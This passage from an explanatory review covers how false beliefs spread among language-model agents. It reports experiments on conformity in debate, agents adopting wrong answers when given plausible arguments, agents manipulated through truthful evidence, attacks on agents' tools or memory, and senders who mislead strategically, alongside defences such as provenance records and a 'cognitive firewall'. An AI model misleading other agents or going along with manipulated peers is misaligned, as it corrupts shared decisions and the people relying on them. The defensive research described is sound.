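Debate can make groups that mix different models less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with mixed models and some with only one. On commonsense questions, two rounds of debate made the majority vote less accurate in every group, by 0.8 to 8 points, though some of these drops are within the margin of error. On school mathematics, debate helped six of the ten groups. A wrong step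 in arithmetic may be easier for another agent to check than a wrong judgement about everyday life.

### What gives a message its influence

The hospital's log lost its sources as well as its uncertainty. Batra and colleagues tested how much a source matters by keeping a message's text the same and changing only its supposed author. The table shows the factor by which each change raised the odds that an agent would choose the message's answer over the alternative.

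| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text appears as the agent's own earlier response, not a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| The peer has a strong track record, not a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| The peer is a professor, not an ordinary member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The first row suggests that if an agent saves a peer's guess to written memory without the peer's name, it may later read the guess as its own conclusion and trust it more. However, the researchers changed labels within a single prompt and did not test long-term memory. The second row shows that agents use information about reliability when they have it, so removing the source also removes information that could make them more careful.

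An agent's stated reasons can also hide the source of its belief. Batra and colleagues made agents answer just after reading the messages, before they wrote any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer during debate, 49–65% already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 13–35% of those that changed it during reflection. In many of the debate cases, the peers' messages had decided the answer before the agent wrote its argument. Another agent that reads the argument could easily mistake it for an independent reason.

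Arguments also make wrong answers more persuasive. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues told an agent that its previous answer was correct, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
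| With a claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| With general text that did not solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| With a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than in an ordinary debate and the comparison between models is biased against GPT-4o. But a plausible argument had the strongest effect on all three models. Blue's log entry would probably do more damage if blue added a plausible reason for red's supposed belief.

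### Whether the network matters

In classical models of opinion, agents repeatedly move towards the average of their neighbours' views. The group ends up near its starting average, and gets there faster in a network with high algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected the whole network is. Dhayalkar (2026) tested whether language models behave this way in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*.

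Dhayalkar gave eight open models a claim, a prior confidence in it and a message stating a peer's confidence, then measured their new confidence. The models often did not average the two confidence levels, and 5–24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's view. Many models' confidence also drifted in one direction whatever the peer said. If each round raises a group's average confidence by 0.02, thirty rounds raise it by 0.6, regardless of the agents' positions in the network. A similar build-up of small errors led the robots to lose confidence in the lift.

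He then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. Connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the groups' final average confidence. Simulated groups based on four of the eight models usually came to believe false claims, while those based on the other four rejected them. In real groups of twelve agents, changing the network shifted the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and no real group was larger than twelve.

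The wording of messages mattered more than the network. When Dhayalkar varied only the style of the simulated agents' messages (neutral, assertive, hedged or wordy), the final average varied by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model. Hedged messages raised the average for some models and lowered it for others. So even if an agent keeps "probably" in a message, the receiver may not treat it as a sign of doubt.

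The title's claim is too broad if it includes systems in which agents have different roles. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run each task with and without a planted error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. They use these measurements to estimate how much of a change each agent passes on, then combine the estimates along the routes messages take. In a simple chain, if one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on half of what it receives, 40% reaches the end.

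The predictions ranked how vulnerable different set-ups were in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate steps. In this model, the effect of an error depends on where it enters, which agents communicate with each other, and which agent gives the final answer.

Dhayalkar measures something different from Yu and colleagues. Rearranging agents changes little if they all run the same model and drift in the same direction, but when a single error enters a workflow, the result can depend heavily on whether the next agent checks it or copies it.

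There is less evidence about group size. Hao and colleagues found that the number of agents affects the rate of conformity. Results on persistent minorities conflict. In Dhayalkar's simulations, making 10% of agents refuse to change their minds moved the average by at most 0.15 and mainly prevented agreement. In *Believed but Not Said*, one persistent agent in a group of ten led nearly half of the others to a false answer. The results may differ because that agent could argue its case to the whole group in every round, while each simulated agent responded to one neighbour's stated confidence at a time.

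### Estimating how an error passes from sender to receiver

A wrong message sometimes improves the receiver's answer, for example when a visible mistake prompts it to check the problem again. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for this in a model called IE-Prop. It estimates the probability that a receiver's answer is wrong as

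P(receiver is wrong) = σ(*b* + (1 − *r*)*δ*₀ + *rδ*₁)

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The number *b* summarises signs of error in the receiver's own output, such as low confidence, and *r* is the estimated probability that the sender is wrong. The term *δ*₀ is the effect of the exchange if the sender is right, and *δ*₁ is the effect if the sender is wrong. A trained network estimates both from the task, the two agents' roles and what each agent wrote. A positive *δ*₁ means the receiver seems to have adopted the sender's error, and a negative *δ*₁ means the receiver seems to have corrected it. With several senders, the model adds a pair of terms for each.

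Suppose *b* is −1, which gives the receiver a 27% chance of being wrong on its own. With made-up effects of *δ*₀ = −1 and *δ*₁ = 2 when the receiver accepts the message, and *δ*₀ = 1 and *δ*₁ = −1 when it rejects the message, the formula gives these risks.

| | Sender is 10% likely to be wrong | Sender is 80% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver accepts the message | 15% | 60% |
| Receiver rejects the message | 45% | 17% |

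When a sender is unreliable, accepting its message raises the receiver's risk of error, and rejecting it lowers that risk. PropUQ-MAS, an earlier model that Ganguly and colleagues compare with their own IE-Prop, leaves out the effect of rejection, since a less reliable sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk. In IE-Prop, each receiver's estimated risk becomes the sender risk, *r*, for the agents it writes to, so the model can track how an error spreads through a chain of agents.

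Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four small Qwen3 agents. They scored it by how often it gave a higher risk to a wrong final answer than to a right one, where guessing scores 0.5. On average, IE-Prop scored about 0.05 higher than PropUQ-MAS. In 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions, it also beat a version that ignored the senders' messages. Its scores ranged from almost 0.9 in some mathematics settings to about 0.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model on medical questions. Following risk along a chain of agents raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

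IE-Prop needs the receiver's finished output, so it can flag an answer for review but cannot stop the agent from accepting the message. The effects it learns are associations. A negative *δ*₁ means that when the sender is wrong, exchanges of this kind tend to go with right answers, but the wrong message may not have caused the correction.

### What the experiments measure

Only one of these studies asks agents about each other's beliefs.

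| Study | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, the 2023 team experiment | What agents say their teammates know, as judged by annotators |
| Batra and colleagues | Each agent's answer and how strongly it leans towards it |
| Hao and colleagues | Each agent's answer and the majority vote |
| Wynn and colleagues | The majority vote |
| Dhayalkar | Each agent's own confidence in a claim |
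| Ganguly and colleagues | Whether each agent's answer is right |
| Yu and colleagues | Changes in the content of messages, and final answers |

The debate experiments therefore show that agents' answers become dependent on each other, but not whether the agents realise it. An agent could know that its peers had copied each other and still find their repeated argument persuasive. PHANTOM-BENCH comes closer to testing this awareness because agents must report what the others privately believe, though not what those beliefs are based on.

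Agents clearly respond to how many peers agree. When Hao and colleagues controlled the answers of an agent's four peers, its accuracy was 6% if none of them was right, 14% if one was, 61% if two were and 89% if three were. Agreement is useful evidence when peers have worked separately, so this result alone does not show that agents treat copied answers as additional evidence. A direct test would compare how agents respond to repeated findings and to separate ones.

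## Preventing and correcting mistaken beliefs about other agents

A mistaken belief about another agent is easiest to correct before anyone acts on it. At the fork, blue could have avoided its mistake by asking red one well-chosen question.

### Choosing what to ask

After red turned, blue calculated probabilities of 0.50, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.06 for the four remaining explanations. An observer that acts on the most likely one will be wrong half the time. If it keeps track of all four, it can look for a question or test that would help tell them apart.

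Suppose blue can ask red one question, and red will answer truthfully. Blue can compare questions by their expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer would reduce blue's uncertainty. This is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Blue also has to choose a corridor. Suppose the short one saves two minutes if it is clear and adds six if it is blocked. With the error rates used for the robots' log, the chance that it is blocked is 26%. Blue should take the short corridor only if that chance is below 25%, so without more information it takes the long one. The last column shows the average time each option saves, before subtracting the time spent asking or looking.

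| What blue does | Information about red's goal and belief | Information about red's belief alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether red is going to charge | 0.99 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.6 minutes |
| Asks whether red thinks the short corridor is blocked | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits | 1.3 minutes |
| Looks down the short corridor | – | – | 1.5 minutes |

Asking about charging gives the most information, because the two answers are almost equally likely. But asking what red believes about the corridor is twice as useful for choosing a route. Blue could also wait to see whether red stops at the charging station, which would reveal as much as asking about it. Looking down the corridor is best if it takes at most about eight seconds longer than asking, and it doesn't require blue to infer anything about red's mind.

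These values depend on blue's list of explanations. If the list omits charging, blue is already certain how red would answer the question about charging, so it assigns no value to asking. An open question, such as why red took the long corridor, could reveal the missing explanation, but blue can't calculate that question's value in advance because the explanation isn't on its list.

### Deciding whether to learn from another agent

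When an agent can't or won't answer questions, an observer has to decide whether to learn by watching it or by exploring. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied this decision with a treasure hunt. The player has to reach a particular chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. One of several wizards has the amulet that opens the barrier, but the player doesn't know which. Another agent knows, but it may be heading for a different chest. On each turn, the player can take a step or, for fewer points, watch the other agent take one.

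In a longer study by the same team, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, give the expected cost of watching first as

*Q* = Σ *p*ᵢ(*cT*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ)

Each *i* is a hypothesis about what the other agent wants and believes, and *p*ᵢ is its probability according to inverse planning. *T*ᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch to find the right wizard or rule out the hypothesis. *c* is the cost of watching one step, and *C*ᵢ is the cost of the rest of the trip. The player should watch only if *Q* is lower than the cost of exploring alone.

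Suppose the player would lose 40 points by exploring alone, and there is a 60% chance that the other agent wants the same chest. If it does, watching it for four steps at 1 point each would reveal the wizard, and the remaining trip would use 25 points, for a total loss of 29. If it doesn't, the player would find out after three steps and still have to explore, for a total loss of 43. The average loss from watching first is therefore 34.6 points, so the player should watch for one step and recalculate. If the chance were only 20%, the average loss would be 40.2 points and the player should explore alone.

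In the 2025 study, the number of steps that 206 people watched on each map correlated at 0.83 with the model's choices. The table shows what people and different versions of the model spent on average.

| Player | Points spent |
|---|---|
| Full model | 76.7 |
| People | 77.4 |
| Model that infers goals but ignores the option of exploring alone | 78.9 |
| Model that compares costs but assumes the other agent has the same goal | 83.7 |
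| Model that watches until the other agent stops or visits a wizard | 86.0 |

The standard errors are about 4 points, so the small differences may not be meaningful. Assuming that the other agent shared the player's goal, a form of egocentric projection, hurt performance much more than ignoring the option of exploring alone.

In part of the 2026 study, which had 298 participants, people chose whether to watch an expert that knew where the amulet was or a novice that didn't. When there were few wizards and the novice was near one, people preferred to watch the novice. If the novice kept searching after visiting that wizard, the amulet had to be elsewhere. When there were many wizards, people preferred the expert. The best agent to watch is therefore the one whose next actions will reveal the most, even if another agent knows more.

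Both studies tested how well the model matches people's choices, not whether it keeps AI agents from misjudging each other. The players also knew which agents were experts, but hospital robots would have to infer this.

### Recording what a message is based on

Agents can limit how far a mistake spreads by changing what they write to each other. For example, each agent can simply record its own judgement before reading anyone else's. The debate experiments and PHANTOM-BENCH's disclosure result both support this, though copies of one model can still make the same errors.

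Agents can also separate what they observed from what they inferred. Blue's entry in the robots' log gave only the inference. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents store each belief with five pieces of information. Blue's entry might then look like this.

| What the record contains | Blue's entry |
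|---|---|
| Strength of the belief | 28% that red believes the short corridor is blocked |
| Uncertainty | High, because a low battery would also explain the turn |
| Evidence | Blue saw red turn into the long corridor once |
| Reliability of the source | Blue's camera shows where red goes, but not why |
| Vulnerability to manipulation | Low, because nobody was trying to persuade blue |

Green could not have mistaken this for a report from red. A record of each claim's source (its provenance) would also have shown that the dispatcher's entry and red's own entry came from the same turn, so their agreement would not have counted as further evidence.

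Earlier work includes parts of this idea. In *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework*, a 2023 model of argument exchange, simulated agents share individually labelled pieces of evidence, so they never count the same piece twice. *MITRA* (2012) introduces a notation that lists every agent who forwarded a message. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) separates persuasive text from evidence that a program can check, such as a signed sensor reading.

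Li and colleagues add two checks on how beliefs change. A "cognitive firewall" blocks large changes that exploit a vulnerability and lack enough evidence. The second check gives less weight to a group's agreement if its members rely on the same sources, have little evidence, seem to be coordinating or all belong to one cluster. The second check would be more useful against an information cascade, but its equation doesn't specify how to combine these four warning signs.

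In tests on 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a prototype of the firewall reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. It also stopped every attack in 400 cases that targeted an agent's tools or memory, though the unprotected agent had fallen for only 6.5% of them. Neither benchmark tests whether a mistaken belief spreads from one agent to another. The proposal's other evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers assumed how beliefs change.

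Even a complete record can mislead. Brömme (2026) points out in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a cryptographic hash reveals whether someone has altered a record, but not whether the record is true. A tamper-proof log would therefore preserve an agent's mistaken belief about another agent. True evidence can also support a false conclusion. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), all 14 models accepted rumours that no single piece of the evidence established.

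### Working out what the sender should have believed

A receiver can know what evidence a sender used without knowing whether the sender interpreted it well. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) treats a message as evidence about how its sender reasons, and only indirectly as evidence about the world. A peer that disagrees may have data the receiver lacks, or it may have misread data they both have. Agents that reason very differently can write the same message, so the receiver needs a history of the peer's messages to tell which explanation is more likely.

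After a mobile network outage, so many phones may try to reconnect that they jam the control channels, and almost no data gets through. An agent that monitors only data traffic may conclude that the network is idle and report this to an energy-saving agent. If the energy-saving agent believes the report, it may switch off capacity and turn the congestion into another outage.

The receiver decides how much to trust a message by comparing the sender's stated belief with what an agent with the sender's data should have believed. It divides the sender's stated confidence by the distance between the two beliefs, and gives the message more weight when the ratio is higher.

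Chergui and colleagues tested this in a simulated network with five agents, each a 1-billion-parameter language model. Only the Mobility Manager had learned to recognise this kind of congestion. The receiver and the other three agents concluded that the network was idle.

| Peer | Conclusion | Stated confidence | Distance from expected belief | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Congested (right) | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
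| Energy Saver | Idle (wrong) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Slice Guardian | Idle (wrong) | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly Detector | Idle (wrong) | 2.9 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

The receiver gave the most weight to the one peer that was right and chose the correct action in every trial. A rule that reduced trust in peers the more they disagreed ranked all three wrong peers above the right one.

However, the Mobility Manager was further from its expected belief than two of the wrong peers were from theirs. It got the most weight because its stated confidence was about twelve times that of those two peers. If the Energy Saver had been as confident as the Mobility Manager, it would have received more weight, unless the extra confidence had more than doubled its distance from the expected belief. The method may therefore fail when agents are about as confident when wrong as when right, as in the negotiation experiments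 described earlier.

A sender may also want to mislead. Chergui and colleagues apply a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel about senders whose goals differ from the receiver's. Such a sender has a reason to exaggerate, so the receiver can believe only coarse statements, such as "high" or "low". If Δ measures how far apart the goals are, the number of levels the sender can credibly distinguish is

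−½ + ½√(1 + 2/Δ), rounded up

This gives five levels when Δ is 0.02 and two when it is 0.1. When Δ is 0.25 or more, there is only one level, so the message carries no information. Better provenance helps here only if it gives the receiver something to check.

### Why confirmations never produce common knowledge

Even honest agents can't be sure what others know if messages sometimes get lost. In the coordinated-attack problem, two allied generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture their messengers. General A sends a message to attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. If that arrives, B doesn't know it did, so A has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

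No cleverer scheme can solve this. Suppose a scheme guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and that they attack only after some messages have arrived. Consider the case in which they attack after the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last delivered message can't tell whether it arrived and so attacks either way, which means the other general must attack even if the message is lost. They would therefore also attack after one fewer delivery, which is a contradiction. In 1990, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses published a general proof that agents cannot gain common knowledge over a channel that may lose messages.

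In practice, agents usually need only enough confidence to make acting worthwhile. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter needs to be at least 55% confident that the other will go after the stag. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Red proposes the hunt and goes only if it receives a confirmation, while blue confirms and goes if it receives the proposal. After confirming, blue can be 90% confident that red will go. If red hears nothing, the chance that blue received the proposal is only 47%, which is below the 55% threshold, so red is right to stay away.

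With this plan, blue hunts the stag alone 9% of the time. If it sends three confirmations, and the chance of losing each one is independent of the others, this falls to 0.09%. More confirmations would reduce the risk further but never eliminate it. If even a small risk is unacceptable, designers can change the task so that an agent that acts alone does no harm and can try again. Language-model agents should also restate the plan when they confirm it, because they can misunderstand a message they receive.

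### Detecting and correcting a person's false belief

Some systems are designed to detect false beliefs that people already hold. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) describes an early example, which observed teams of three people searching a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The players left numbered markers to show which rooms held victims, but one player's instructions swapped the meanings of markers 1 and 2. The system used what the players saw and which markers they placed to infer who had the different instructions.

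The system identified the right player 65% of the time in tests on 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 other missions, it was right 41% of the time, and human observers did no better than chance. It often failed when players rarely used markers or invented their own meanings for them. Soares and colleagues suggested that such a system could correct the player's belief, but they tested only detection.

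The agent in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) also tries to correct a person's mistaken belief about what it has learned. The person teaches it a rule for sorting cards, such as sorting by shape. Teachers tend to keep showing cards that fit the rule and forget those that would exclude other rules, so they may think the agent has understood when it hasn't. The agent uses an interactive POMDP to estimate what the teacher thinks it knows. If the estimate differs enough from what the agent does know, it tells the teacher, for example, that the rule seems to be about shape but could still be about how the shapes are filled.

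Thirty people taught this agent and two simpler ones that could also give two pieces of feedback at a time but did not model the teacher's beliefs. After double feedback, people chose more informative cards when teaching the belief-modelling agent, and they rated its feedback as more useful. But its lessons were not significantly shorter, and many participants found the agents equally easy to teach or could not tell them apart. The clearest sign that a teacher held a false belief was trying to end the lesson before the agent knew the rule. Teachers did this less often with the belief-modelling agent, but the difference could be due to chance.

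Sarah could clear up David's suspicion the same way, by telling him she thought he wanted his book on the coffee table.

### Whether resisting wrong peers means ignoring right ones

Agents can also become harder to persuade, but they may then reject correct information too. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures this trade-off in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered questions alone, then again after reading scripted answers from peers that all disagreed with it. The paper defines resistance as the percentage of right answers a model keeps when its peers are all wrong, and receptivity as the percentage of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are all right.

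The researchers tried six prompting methods. The table shows how four of them changed resistance and receptivity, in percentage points. The three columns are benchmarks of broad knowledge (MMLU), difficult science (GPQA) and factual recall (SimpleQA).

| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, the strongest earlier method | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
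| Judge on the merits and change only for a reason the model can name | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

On MMLU, Reflection makes an agent more accurate overall only if the agent is right when its peers are all wrong about twice as often as it is wrong when they are all right. Among equally capable agents that work separately, a unanimous group is usually more reliable than the one agent that disagrees, so Reflection would probably lower accuracy.

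The objection therefore holds for prompts that only change how much an agent trusts its peers. The agent can't tell from the conversation which peers are right, so these prompts make it more sceptical of all of them. Adding a dissenting peer helped when that peer was right. Models then gave up 15.3% of their correct MMLU answers for the majority's wrong one, down from 22.8%. A method that added a different wrong answer had no clear benefit.

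On MMLU subjects where models can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, step-by-step reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It did so because it gave the models evidence that did not come from their peers. It had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall.

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents work out such answers before seeing their peers' responses. They did not test this order, because the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the models reasoned. They also expect looking up a fact or using a tool to help when reasoning cannot, but have not tested that either. They changed only the prompts, so training might still make models more selective.

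Blue could make an independent check of this kind by looking down the short corridor. This would give blue a reason to ignore the log if the corridor was clear and to follow the log if the corridor was blocked.
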